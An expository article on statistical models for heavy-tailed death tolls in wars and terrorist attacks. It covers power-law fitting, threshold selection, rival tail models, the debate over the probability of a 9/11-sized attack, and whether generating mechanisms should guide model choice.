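# Generating mechanisms for heavy-tailed event sizes and their role in choosing a model to extrapolate

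## Heavy-tailed event sizes and the models fitted to them

The number of people killed in a war, a terrorist attack or a riot varies over several orders of magnitude. The median interstate war since 1823 caused about 7,900 battle deaths (soldiers killed in the fighting), while the Second World War caused 16,634,907, roughly 2,100 times as many. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) takes both figures from the Correlates of War project, a standard list of modern wars. Researchers who want to estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record usually fit a curve to the recorded sizes and extrapolate beyond the largest. Several curves often fit the record about equally well but give very different probabilities for larger events. One way to choose among them is to ask whether a plausible process of fighting or spreading, called a generating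 mechanism, would produce one curve rather than another.

Event size, or severity, is the magnitude of a single event, usually its death toll. Most everyday quantities cluster around a typical value. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the example of adult height, where even the most extreme people differ from the mean by only about a factor of two. War sizes vary far more. Clauset (2020), in *On the Frequency and Severity of Interstate Wars*, imagines a United States where the average height is still 1.7 metres but heights vary the way war sizes do. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would record long runs of tiny people and, rarely, a person tall enough to shift the national average.

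### The power law and its exponent

Two functions describe how sizes vary. The density $p(x)$ gives the probability, per unit of size, of an event near size $x$. The exceedance probability gives the chance that an event is at least as large as $x$:

$$P(x) = \Pr(X \ge x) = \int_x^\infty p(y)\,dy$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The best-known case is the power law, whose density falls as size to the power minus α:

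$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{x_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad P(x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

Both formulas hold only for $x \ge x_{\min}$, the tail threshold. A threshold is necessary because $x^{-\alpha}$ grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, and in practice few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. A tail model is a curve fitted only to the events above the threshold.

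With exponent α, an event at least ten times larger is $10^{\alpha-1}$ times rarer, whatever the starting size. For deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports α = 2.4 above a threshold of 10 deaths, so an attack at least ten times as deadly is about 25 times rarer. Clauset's estimate for interstate wars is α = 1.53 above 7,061 battle deaths, so a war at least ten times as large is only about 3.4 times rarer. For a hundredfold increase in size, attacks become about 630 times rarer and wars between 11 and 12 times rarer.

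Multiplying the number of events in a size class by their average size gives the total deaths in that class. With α = 2.4, each tenfold size class holds about 0.4 times as many deaths as the class below it, so the many smaller attacks account for most of the deaths. With α = 1.53, each class holds about three times as many deaths as the class below it, so the few largest wars account for most of them.

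This is also why some power laws have no finite mean. The mean is proportional to the integral of $x \cdot x^{-\alpha}$, which converges only if α is greater than 2. The variance is finite only if α is greater than 3. The terrorism fit therefore has a finite mean (35 deaths for attacks above the threshold) but an infinite variance, while both are infinite for the war fit. Low exponents are common for deaths in conflict. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) reports values from 1.54 to 1.64 in three conflict databases, and 1.51 for deaths in earthquakes.

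Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts of the past two thousand years and found that casualty counts had a tail so heavy that the mean looked infinite. They point out that no war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite and the true curve must bend down before it reaches the world's population. The bounded and unbounded curves are nearly the same over the recorded range and separate only near the bound. An infinite mean in a fitted model is best taken as a warning that the average casualty count of past wars depends heavily on the largest one so far and can jump when a larger one occurs.

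### Richardson's straight line

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, published the pattern for wars in 1948. *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (Brian Hayes, American Scientist, 2002) describes his method. Richardson read through histories, starting with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and listed conflicts from about 1820 on. He counted deaths that another person had caused deliberately, including murders, and left out famine and disease. Since historians seldom agree on a death toll, he sorted conflicts by magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the toll, which he could usually estimate to within half a unit. A conflict of magnitude 6 might therefore have killed from 316,000 to 3.2 million people.

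*Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) gives Richardson's counts: 188 conflicts of around a thousand deaths, 63 of around ten thousand, 24 of around a hundred thousand, 5 of around a million, and 2 (the world wars) of around ten million. Each tenfold step in size cuts the number by a factor of about three, which corresponds to α of about 1.5. The counts are less certain than they look, because a later rearrangement of the same list, used by Hayes, has seven conflicts of around a million deaths instead of five. The finding that war sizes approximately follow a power law is now called Richardson's law. The exponent has held up well, since Clauset got 1.53 from a different list that covers only interstate wars and includes nearly sixty more years of data.

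Taking logarithms of the power-law density gives $\ln p(x) = -\alpha \ln x + \text{constant}$, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. For decades researchers looked for such a line and measured its slope by least squares. Many plotted the exceedance probability instead, whose slope is shallower by one, so Cederman's slope of −0.41 for interstate wars means α = 1.41. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky, in *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, used this method to replicate Richardson's result on Correlates of War data. They accepted a power law wherever the line had a statistically significant slope. This is a very weak test, because under any distribution the number of events above a given size falls as that size rises. Their plots bent away from the line among the largest wars, which matter most for extrapolation, and they then analysed the top tenth separately.

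### Other curves that fit

A roughly straight line is weak evidence because other curves can produce one. These are the main tail models for event sizes, each for $x \ge x_{\min}$:

| Tail model | Formula | Behaviour at very large sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $P(x) = (x/x_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}$ | Falls by the same factor at every tenfold step |
| Log-normal | $p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x}\exp\left[-\frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$ | Falls by a growing factor, slowly at first |
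| Stretched exponential | $P(x) = \exp\left[-\lambda(x^\beta - x_{\min}^\beta)\right]$ | Heavy-tailed if β is below 1, but thinner than any power law |
| Tapered Pareto | $P(x) = (x/x_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}\exp\left[-\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_c}\right]$ | A power law well below the cutoff $x_c$, close to exponential beyond it |
| Generalized Pareto (GPD) | $P(x) = \left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-x_{\min}}{s}\right]^{-1/\xi}$ | Power-law, exponential or bounded, depending on ξ |

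A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On logarithmic axes the log-normal density is a parabola, and when σ is large the parabola is so wide that a short stretch of it looks straight. With σ = 2, the slope steepens by only about 0.6 over a tenfold range of sizes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on these axes.

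The tapered Pareto makes events larger than the cutoff $x_c$ much rarer than the power law alone would. (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman use a similar model that applies the exponential factor to the density.) A cutoff can have almost no visible effect on the data and still greatly change the forecast. If $x_c$ equals the size of the largest event on record, the taper lowers the exceedance probability for events a tenth of that size by less than 10 percent, which is too little to detect in any realistic data set. For an event ten times the record, it lowers the probability by a factor of about 22,000.

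The GPD has a scale $s$ and a shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ gives a tail that approaches a power law, with

$$\xi = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}$$

so the terrorism exponent of 2.4 corresponds to ξ = 0.71 and the war exponent of 1.53 to ξ = 1.9. If ξ is zero the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If ξ is negative there is a largest possible size, $x_{\min} + s/|\xi|$. The appeal of the GPD comes from a theorem of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. For a very broad class of distributions, the part above a threshold comes ever closer to a GPD as the threshold rises. The theorem requires no knowledge of how the events arise. Nor does it guarantee that the threshold in a given data set is high enough, and raising it leaves fewer events to fit.

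### Estimating the exponent and the threshold

Least squares on a log-log plot also tends to give the wrong exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman generated 10,000 values from a power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to their histogram. The slope implied α = 1.39. An analyst who trusted that estimate would think an event ten times larger is 2.5 times rarer, when it is 32 times rarer, and the standard error of the fit would not reveal the mistake. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* describes a similar experiment and result.

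The remedy in both works is maximum likelihood, which selects the exponent that makes the recorded sizes most probable. For $n$ events above the threshold, with sizes $x_1$ to $x_n$, this gives

$$\hat\alpha - 1 = \frac{n}{\ln(x_1/x_{\min}) + \ln(x_2/x_{\min}) + \cdots + \ln(x_n/x_{\min})}$$

The estimate $\hat\alpha - 1$ is one divided by the average logarithm of each event's size divided by the threshold. Its standard error is about $(\hat\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$. Clauset's war tail has 51 events, which gives 0.53/√51, or the ±0.07 he reports.

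The threshold has to come from the data too. If it is too low, events that do not follow a power law distort the exponent; if it is too high, the analyst throws away good data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman try each candidate threshold in turn, fit α above it, and compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the widest gap between the record and the fitted curve. If a fraction $S(x)$ of the recorded tail events are at least as large as $x$, this distance is

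$$D = \max_{x \ge x_{\min}} |P(x) - S(x)|$$

They keep the threshold that makes it smallest. In their tests about 50 tail events were enough for a usable exponent, but locating the threshold well took around 1,000 in a deliberately hard case. The war record barely meets the lower figure. For terrorism they put 547 attacks in the tail, with an uncertainty of 1,663 on that number, so the data hardly fix where the tail begins.

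A power law can be fitted to any data set, so the next step is to test the fit. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and refits a power law to each. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose distance $D$ exceeds that of the real data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. The p-value for interstate wars is 0.78, well above that threshold, but this is weaker evidence for a power law than it seems, because samples of 100 or fewer from a log-normal or an exponential typically pass too.

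A likelihood ratio test then compares the power law with a rival by measuring which curve makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that researchers had claimed as power laws. Seventeen passed the test of fit. The power law clearly beat every alternative in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. For terrorist attacks, and for wars measured by deaths relative to population, the log-normal and the stretched exponential remained plausible. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, found the same for a pool of interstate, civil and colonial wars since 1816. A power law with α = 1.74 above 9,540 deaths passes the test of fit, but the log-normal cannot be excluded.

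When curves fit the data about equally well, choosing between them matters little for describing past events. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn that the choice matters a great deal for extrapolation, because such curves can differ enormously beyond the data. Estimating the chance of a war larger than any on record is one example. They advise looking for "a mechanistic or other non-statistical argument" in favour of one curve.

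### A fitted curve and a mechanism

A generating mechanism is a stated process that, when run forward, produces the observed distribution of sizes, while a fitted curve only summarizes the sizes. The two can be confused because of terminology. Clauset calls the power law a plausible "data-generating process" for the 51 largest interstate wars. Statisticians use that term to mean that the sizes look like independent random draws from the curve, not to explain how any of the wars became large.

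Clauset, Walter and colleagues model a war's total battle deaths by starting with the deaths in its first year. They multiply each year's deaths by a random escalation factor to get the next year's, then add up the yearly deaths when the war ends. Unlike a fitted curve, this model can also be checked against yearly death counts, which should rise and fall by factors of the predicted size.

Reproducing the right curve does not establish a mechanism, though. An early attempt, *Stochastic Models for the Duration and Magnitude of a "Deadly Quarrel"* (Weiss, 1963), treated a war as a process in which the chances of further deaths and of an ending depend only on the deaths so far and the time they took. Deriving a distribution of war sizes from such chances is fairly direct, but Weiss notes that working back from the distribution to the chances is harder. He found functions that reproduce Richardson's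 table of 315 wars, but he constructed them to match the table, so the match is not independent evidence that wars work this way. A loosely stated mechanism may also be consistent with more than one curve. González-Val observes that random growth in battle deaths could lead to either a power law or a log-normal.

Forty years after Weiss, Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, still called Richardson's law "a regularity in search of a theory". Researchers now differ in how much they rely on a mechanism to choose a curve. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits only a power law, because a model of armed groups merging and breaking up leads to one. Clauset and Woodard saw no mechanism-based model of terrorism with demonstrated predictive power at the global scale, so they fitted several curves to estimate the chance of an attack as large as that of 11 September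 2001.

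## What the record alone says about another attack the size of 9/11

The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, by Clauset and Woodard's count. The next deadliest attack in their data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard wanted to know how surprising 9/11 should look to someone who knows only about the other attacks. Their source, the RAND-MIPT database, lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least 10 people. That is about twenty times as many tail events as there are for interstate wars, so if a long record can settle which curve to use, this one should.

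The *Annals of Applied Statistics* published the paper with six commentaries from 2013, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Two of them include new fits to the data, which give much lower probabilities.

### How the estimate works

A simplified version of the calculation shows what the extrapolation involves. Under a power law with α = 2.4 and a tail threshold of 10 deaths, the chance that a single tail attack reaches the size of 9/11 is

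$$P(2749) = \left(\frac{2749}{10}\right)^{-1.4} \approx 0.000385$$

or about 1 in 2,600. The chance that at least one of 994 such attacks reaches it is $1-(1-0.000385)^{994}$, or about 0.32. Apart from 9/11 itself, the data stop at about 500 deaths, so this answer depends on the curve keeping its slope for another factor of five.

The answer also depends on where the curve starts. If the same power law begins at one death instead of ten, the answer drops to 0.18. That version predicts that 4.0 percent of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, but the true share is 7.5 percent.

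This simple version treats α as known exactly. Clauset and Woodard's algorithm allows for the uncertainty in it:

1. Remove 9/11 from the record, so that it cannot influence the estimate of its own probability.
2. Draw attack sizes at random from the rest, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as long as the record. Some attacks turn up several times and others not at all. The result, a bootstrap sample, imitates a record that chance might have produced instead.
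3. Fit a tail model to the sample. The threshold either stays at 10 or is chosen afresh by minimizing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Count the attacks above it, $n_{\text{tail}}$.
4. Compute the chance that at least one tail attack is as large as 9/11, $\rho = 1-[1-P(2749)]^{\,n_{\text{tail}}+1}$. The extra one stands for the attack removed at the start.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average of the ρ values is the estimate, and the range containing the middle 90 percent of them is the interval.

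Clauset and Woodard tested the algorithm on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. With 100 events or more, its estimates were within a few percent of that probability on average. But they fitted a power law to data drawn from a power law, so the test shows only that the method works when the fitted curve has the right form. They acknowledge that the algorithm's output does not show when it is wrong.

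### Three curves the data cannot separate

They therefore ran it with three tail models:

| Tail model | Threshold | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Fixed at 10 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.299 | 0.203–0.405 |
| Power law | Estimated | 1 in 29,000 | 0.347 | 0.182–0.669 |
| Stretched exponential | Fixed at 10 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.187 | 0.115–0.272 |
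| Log-normal | Fixed at 10 | 1 in 111,000 | 0.112 | 0.063–0.172 |

Likelihood ratio tests did not clearly favor any of the three curves. The log-normal fit slightly better than the power law, by 0.28 standard errors (p = 0.78), and the power law fit better than the stretched exponential by 0.77 standard errors (p = 0.44). Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they discard a curve. The log-normal, nominally the best fit, gives the lowest estimate.

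Clauset and Woodard decided in advance to call 9/11 statistically unlikely only if its estimated probability was below about 0.01. All three curves put the probability well above that, so the main conclusion, that 9/11 was not an outlier, holds whichever of the three is right. But the estimates differ enough that an insurer would have to charge about three times as much for the same risk under the power law as under the log-normal. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average the three results, since an average would hide the disagreement and could give a falsely precise interval.

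Letting the algorithm choose the threshold raises the estimate and widens the interval. The average α over all the bootstrap samples was 2.40. The algorithm chose a threshold of 9 or 10 deaths in 48 percent of the samples. In another 15 percent it chose 4 or 5, which gave α = 2.21 and so a heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard attribute this to a slight bend in the data, perhaps from combining several kinds of attack. Gill (2013) suspects that the two clusters of thresholds reflect two or more eras of terrorism.

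The estimate also depends on which data are used. The attacks before 1998, mostly international ones, make up 12 percent of the database and give a probability of 0.475 for at least one international attack the size of 9/11 over the whole period. The full data give 0.347 for any attack of that size, international or not. These estimates cannot both be right, because the probability of any attack cannot be lower than that of an international one, although their intervals overlap. The Global Terrorism Database gives 0.534, with an interval from 0.115 to 0.848. It uses a broader definition of terrorism and includes a 1994 massacre in Rwanda with 1,180 deaths that RAND-MIPT leaves out.

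The effect of the threshold is most striking for attacks in the developed countries of the OECD. The power law gives a probability of 0.028 if the algorithm picks the threshold and 0.225 if the threshold is 10. The sizes of these attacks fall off more slowly above ten deaths than below, so a fit dominated by the many small attacks underestimates how often large ones occur.

### Raising the threshold

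Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the same record, again without 9/11. The power law is the special case of the GPD in which the scale equals the threshold times the shape parameter, $s = x_{\min}\,\xi$, so the GPD can fit data that follow a power law as well as data that depart from one. At each threshold below, their bootstrap intervals for $s - x_{\min}\,\xi$ excluded zero, which they took as a sign that the extra flexibility improved the fit.

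| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Shape ξ (90% interval) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 0.089 (0.031 to 0.183) |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 0.01 (0 to 0.071) |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | 0 (0 to 0.002) |

At a threshold of 10 deaths, the result is close to the log-normal's. At 100, the estimated shape parameter is slightly negative, so the fitted distribution has a maximum of about 3,300 deaths. The probability of exceeding a given size falls to practically zero well below that maximum, so 9/11 is an outlier by this analysis.

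Reich and Porter used a standard plot from extreme value analysis to choose among the thresholds. The plot shows, for each candidate threshold, the average amount by which the attacks above it exceed it. If a GPD holds above some threshold, the average excess follows a straight line from that threshold on. The plot suggested that 10 deaths was too low for the GPD and that 100 was clearly high enough. Reich and Porter describe a higher threshold as the conservative choice, even though it leaves fewer events.

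They also give a reason for a high threshold that doesn't depend on the plot. In the southern United States, rainfall comes mostly from ordinary thunderstorms, but the most extreme rainfall comes mainly from tropical storms. Fitting a curve to thousands of thunderstorms and extending it to hurricane rainfall uses data about one process to predict another, and adding more thunderstorms to the sample does not help. Reich and Porter likewise question whether 853 attacks are really comparable to 9/11.

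The 853 attacks are largely irrelevant to 9/11 if it arose from a different process than a typical bombing with a dozen deaths. But if the same process produces attacks of all sizes, leaving out 820 of them discards most of the evidence. White (2013) takes fitting the tail separately to imply different processes for different levels of terrorist activity. Clauset and Woodard lean towards a single process, because one smooth curve describes attacks over such a wide range of sizes. A list of death tolls doesn't show which process produced each attack.

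For the estimate at a threshold of 100 deaths, Reich and Porter removed 9/11, the largest of what would have been 34 events, which makes the tail look thinner. The effect is much smaller at a threshold of 10, where including 9/11 would lower the power-law exponent only from about 2.40 to 2.39. Leaving 9/11 out makes sense when asking whether the other attacks made it likely, but a forecast of future attacks should include it.

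Reich and Porter found the power-law estimates much less sensitive to the threshold than the GPD's, which partly favours the power law. In their reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard argue that each increase in the threshold shrinks the sample and that a flexible curve can then start to fit noise, while a simple one offers some protection. They add that only the power law had published mechanisms behind it. But the power law's estimates would stay steady even if the true tail bent at 200 deaths, because a power law has only one free parameter once the threshold is fixed and cannot bend. Clauset and Woodard concede that statistics has no clear rule for comparing models fitted above different thresholds, because each threshold leaves a different data set.

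### The few largest attacks

Mohler (2013) found a flaw in how the algorithm picks the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares two exceedance probabilities, and where both are tiny, the gap between them must be tiny too. With a threshold of 10, only 0.4 percent of tail attacks should kill 500 people or more under the power law, so even if the curve were completely wrong about those attacks, the gap there could hardly exceed 0.4 percentage points. The widest gap in Mohler's own power-law fit, to attacks with explosives, was 3.3 percentage points. The algorithm can therefore choose a threshold that fits mid-sized attacks while giving almost no weight to the largest ones, which matter most for 9/11.

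Mohler then looked at the 40 to 50 deadliest explosive attacks, where the fitted power law visibly departs from the data. When he joined two power laws at 80 deaths, with 43 attacks above the join, the historical chance of a 9/11-sized explosive attack fell from 0.37 to about 0.04. The two-piece curve fit better in a likelihood ratio test (p = 0.07). This evidence is modest, and the p-value overstates it because he chose the joining point by looking at the data. He acknowledges that 40 or 50 events may be too few to estimate the tail at all.

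Mohler's other check is whether the existing fit implies plausible death tolls. If α is 2.4 and there are 994 tail attacks, the power law implies a 5 percent chance that the worst of them kills more than about 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance that it kills more than 37,000. With α = 2.2, near the value in 15 percent of the bootstrap samples, these figures rise to 37,000 and 130,000. Mohler asks whether a knife or firearm attack could kill ten thousand people. If not, either the power law fails at some size or all kinds of attack should not be treated as draws from the same distribution.

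A curve that falls off beyond some size would remove the problem. Schoenberg (2013) proposed the tapered Pareto, which seismologists have found to fit some earthquake catalogues slightly better than the plain power law. The tapered Pareto's tail is typically thinner than that of the stretched exponential Clauset and Woodard used. Schoenberg thought 9/11 might be an outlier under this curve, but he did not fit it to the attacks.

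The formula shows how much is at stake. The following figures keep α at 2.4 and the number of tail attacks at 994, and change only the cutoff:

| Cutoff $x_c$ (deaths) | Expected attacks with 100+ deaths | Expected attacks with 500+ deaths | Chance of at least one with 2,749+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.2 | 32% |
| 2,749 | 38 | 3.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 2.5 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 33 | 1.6 | 0.2% |

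Apart from 9/11, the record has 33 attacks with more than 100 deaths and one with about 500. Those counts are closest to the bottom row, but chance alone would move an expected count of 40 up or down by about six, so they are only weak evidence against the top row. A proper fit would adjust α along with the cutoff and change the numbers somewhat. Even so, across the rows the probability of an attack the size of 9/11 falls from one in three to one in five hundred, while the expected number of attacks with over 100 deaths changes by only seven.

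### Whether the intervals are wide enough

The intervals around each estimate are meant to cover the uncertainty that remains after a curve is chosen. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested this by running Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial records of 1,000 attacks, generated from distributions whose true tail they knew. For each record, they checked whether the 90 percent interval contained the true probability of an attack the size of 9/11. They repeated the test 1,000 times in each of six setups, which combined three distributions with a threshold either given as 10 or estimated by the algorithm.

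The intervals contained the true value close to 90 percent of the time in four setups, but only 64 percent and 71 percent in the other two.

The 64 percent came from artificial records of 1,000 attacks each, drawn from a distribution that used real attack sizes below ten deaths and an exact power law above that, with the correct threshold supplied. Only about 70 attacks in each artificial record would lie in the tail, compared with 994 in the real record, so this failure may not occur with the full data.

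The 71 percent is more worrying. Here Cui and colleagues drew attack sizes from a GPD that approaches a power law with α = 2.4 at large sizes but departs from it at smaller ones, and they let the algorithm choose the threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail. Real data are unlikely to follow an exact power law from ten deaths upwards, so this setup is probably closer to how analysts use the method.

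Later theory complicates the idea that the method sets thresholds too low. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), a review, reports a result by Drees and colleagues that the method tends to pick thresholds higher than the best ones. The result applies to very large samples whose tails approach a power law, where a lower threshold would use more good data. The commentators were worried about a finite record whose tail may depart from a power law. Whether a threshold of 10 deaths is too high or too low therefore depends partly on the shape of the tail, which the analyst is trying to learn.

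All of these calculations also treat attack sizes as independent draws from one distribution that stayed the same for forty years. Gill doubts this. Terrorism by home-grown groups declined steeply in Western Europe over the period, while terrorism increased greatly in India and the former Soviet Union. He compared death tolls in four data sets, from different places and years, and thought their shapes varied too much for any single tail model. Schoenberg expects attacks to cluster in time and space, as earthquakes do, and points out that sizes could closely follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent, so the good fit is not evidence of independence. If attacks do come in related bursts, the 994 attacks provide less information than 994 independent draws would, and the bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

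Researchers have since modelled clustering in its own right. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) models daily terrorism deaths from the RAND data, using a model in which one extreme event can raise the chance of others. It calls 9/11 an "extremely large outlier", but the phrase describes a point on a graph and is not the result of a test.

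White uses the assassinations of American presidents to show the danger of assuming a constant process. Someone forecasting in 1864 from the historical record would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three by 1901. Someone forecasting in 1902 from the previous forty years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

### The forecasts for 2012–2021

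Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts that could be tested against new data. They put 9/11 back into the record, kept the threshold at 10 deaths, and estimated the probability of at least one attack the size of 9/11 in the decade from 2012 to 2021.

For this they needed the number of future attacks, which had been very unstable. The yearly count of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The share that killed ten or more people held steady at about 8.3 percent. They therefore kept that share and tried three rates of attack:

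| Tail model | Optimistic: 400 deadly attacks a year | Status quo: 2,000 a year | Pessimistic: 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.117 | 0.461 | 0.944 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.072 | 0.306 | 0.823 |
| Log-normal | 0.043 | 0.193 | 0.643 |

In the first two scenarios, the power law gives between two and three times the log-normal's probability. The attack rate matters more than the choice between the two models, since going from the optimistic to the pessimistic scenario multiplies the power law's probability by eight and the log-normal's by fifteen. Mohler made the same point and narrowed the range by modelling how the attack rate drifts over time. Most of his forecasts had between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with ten or more deaths over the decade. The status quo scenario implies about 1,650, the optimistic one 330 and the pessimistic one 8,300.

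The actual number of deadly attacks seems to have been closest to the status quo scenario. The Global Terrorism Database recorded more than 16,800 attacks in 2014 (Miller 2015, *Overview*) and more than 13,400 in 2016 (START, the University of Maryland consortium that maintains the database). Those totals include attacks that killed nobody. Up to 2007, about 39 percent of the attacks in the database were deadly, and it listed nearly three times as many deadly attacks as RAND-MIPT did. If both ratios still held, there were roughly 2,300 deadly attacks in 2014 and 1,800 in 2016 on the RAND-MIPT scale. The conversion is crude, but both estimates are much closer to 2,000 than to 400 or 10,000.

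No attack in the window reached 2,749 deaths. The largest was the massacre at Tikrit, Iraq, in June 2014. Islamic State fighters captured soldiers and cadets leaving an air academy and shot around 1,700 of them over at least three days. The toll comes from *Tikrit Air Academy (Camp Speicher) massacre*, a factsheet by UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated Islamic State crimes in Iraq. Statista's *Deadliest terrorist attacks worldwide from 1970 to January 2024* ranks it second to 9/11.

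The decade to 2021 passed without a 9/11-sized attack. In the status quo scenario, the log-normal gave that outcome a probability of 1 − 0.193 = 0.807 and the power law gave it 1 − 0.461 = 0.539, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the log-normal. Someone who thought the two equally credible in 2011 should therefore have ended 2021 at 60 percent for the log-normal and 40 percent for the power law. The ratio is 1.1 to 1 in the optimistic scenario. It is 6.4 to 1 in the pessimistic one, but only because the power law made such an attack almost certain at a rate of violence that did not occur.

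A second attack the size of 9/11 would not have settled the matter either, since it would have favoured the power law over the log-normal by only 2.4 to 1 (0.461 to 0.193). Each decade without such an attack favours the log-normal by 1.5 to 1, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than seven such decades in a row, and the attack rate would have to stay constant throughout.

The actual toll at Tikrit weakens the evidence further. By a rough calculation from the published forecasts, the chance of at least one attack with 1,700 or more deaths in the status quo scenario is about 70 percent under the power law and about 40 percent under the log-normal. A decade with one attack near 1,700 deaths and none larger is almost equally probable under both curves, so the odds between them fall back to nearly even.

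That toll is uncertain. Iraq Body Count lists the attack as *625-1566 air force cadets executed by ISIS near Saddam's former palace*. PBS, reporting figures compiled for the US State Department, names a different attack as the deadliest between 9/11 and the end of 2014: the killing of 670 prisoners in Mosul, also in June 2014. Schoenberg had warned that it is often a matter of judgement where one attack ends and the next begins, or whether an event is terrorism or war. Gill had warned that RAND-MIPT itself contains events better described as war crimes. A mass execution of captured soldiers over three days raises both of Schoenberg's questions. Leaving it out would lower the largest toll of the decade and shift the odds back towards the log-normal, quite possibly by more than the absence of another 9/11 did.

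## The argument for preferring models that have a mechanism

The commentaries on their paper left Clauset and Woodard with more curves to choose from than before, and the new fits made 9/11 look less likely. In their reply they defended the power law partly on grounds that have nothing to do with fit. Earlier researchers had already used it for attack sizes, and it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for how often large attacks occur. In steps, the argument is:

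1. Several tail models fit the recorded attack sizes acceptably but give conflicting estimates for a very large attack.
2. Statistical tests cannot settle which estimate to believe.
3. A stated and plausible mechanism is a reason to expect a particular curve, and this reason does not depend on how well the curve fits.
4. The power law has published mechanisms for large terrorist attacks, and its rivals have none.
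5. Estimates from the power law therefore deserve "some amount of priority".

The conclusion is modest, because Clauset and Woodard do not say how much priority a model with a mechanism should get, and they do not withdraw the other estimates. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about which of the published mechanisms, if any, is correct. They think the surest way to reduce the uncertainty is to find and test alternative mechanisms. In their original paper, they did not rely on the argument and called it convenient that their algorithm works "without reference to particular generative mechanisms".

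Step 3 is the weakest. Researchers proposed the published mechanisms to explain a heavy-tailed pattern they had already seen in the data. If the only evidence for a mechanism is that it reproduces the curve, citing it in support of the curve counts the same data twice. Clauset and Woodard also reason from the smooth curve to the mechanism, arguing that researchers should look for an explanation that produces attacks of all sizes. That is sensible, but a mechanism chosen for this reason needs other evidence before it can independently support the smooth curve.

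### What a mechanism adds to a curve

A mechanism with evidence of its own could answer questions that a fitted curve leaves open, such as whether small and large events come from the same process, which could not be determined from the list of death tolls. White reports that terrorism scholars often consider attacks too particular to treat statistically. Clauset and Woodard find it puzzling that the worldwide distribution is smooth even though each attack depends on local accidents. They had earlier suggested that local processes are roughly independent and average out, just as birth rates are steady although any one conception is a matter of chance. But averaging explains only why the distribution is stable, not its shape, because it would stabilize a log-normal just as well as a power law.

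A mechanism also lets the analyst derive the functional form of the distribution from stated steps instead of picking it from a list. Some derivations fix the exponent too, which leaves less to estimate.

A mechanism can also show where a cutoff lies, which the record of attacks gives little evidence of. If the number of people within reach of a weapon sets the limit, researchers can estimate it from data on crowds and weapons without waiting for attacks large enough to reveal it.

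Finally, a mechanism can show when past data are no longer a guide to the future. Coles's standard textbook, *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001), uses the highest sea level of each year at Port Pirie in South Australia from 1923 to 1987. The record shows no strong sign of change, but Coles asks how anyone could estimate the levels of the next thousand years without knowing how the climate will change. Terrorism estimates have the same problem, because Clauset and Woodard note that their database contains only attacks that happened, so their estimates assume past levels of prevention. An analyst can't work out from a curve alone how better policing would change its tail, but could do so with a model of how attacks grow, by changing the part that policing affects and running the model again.

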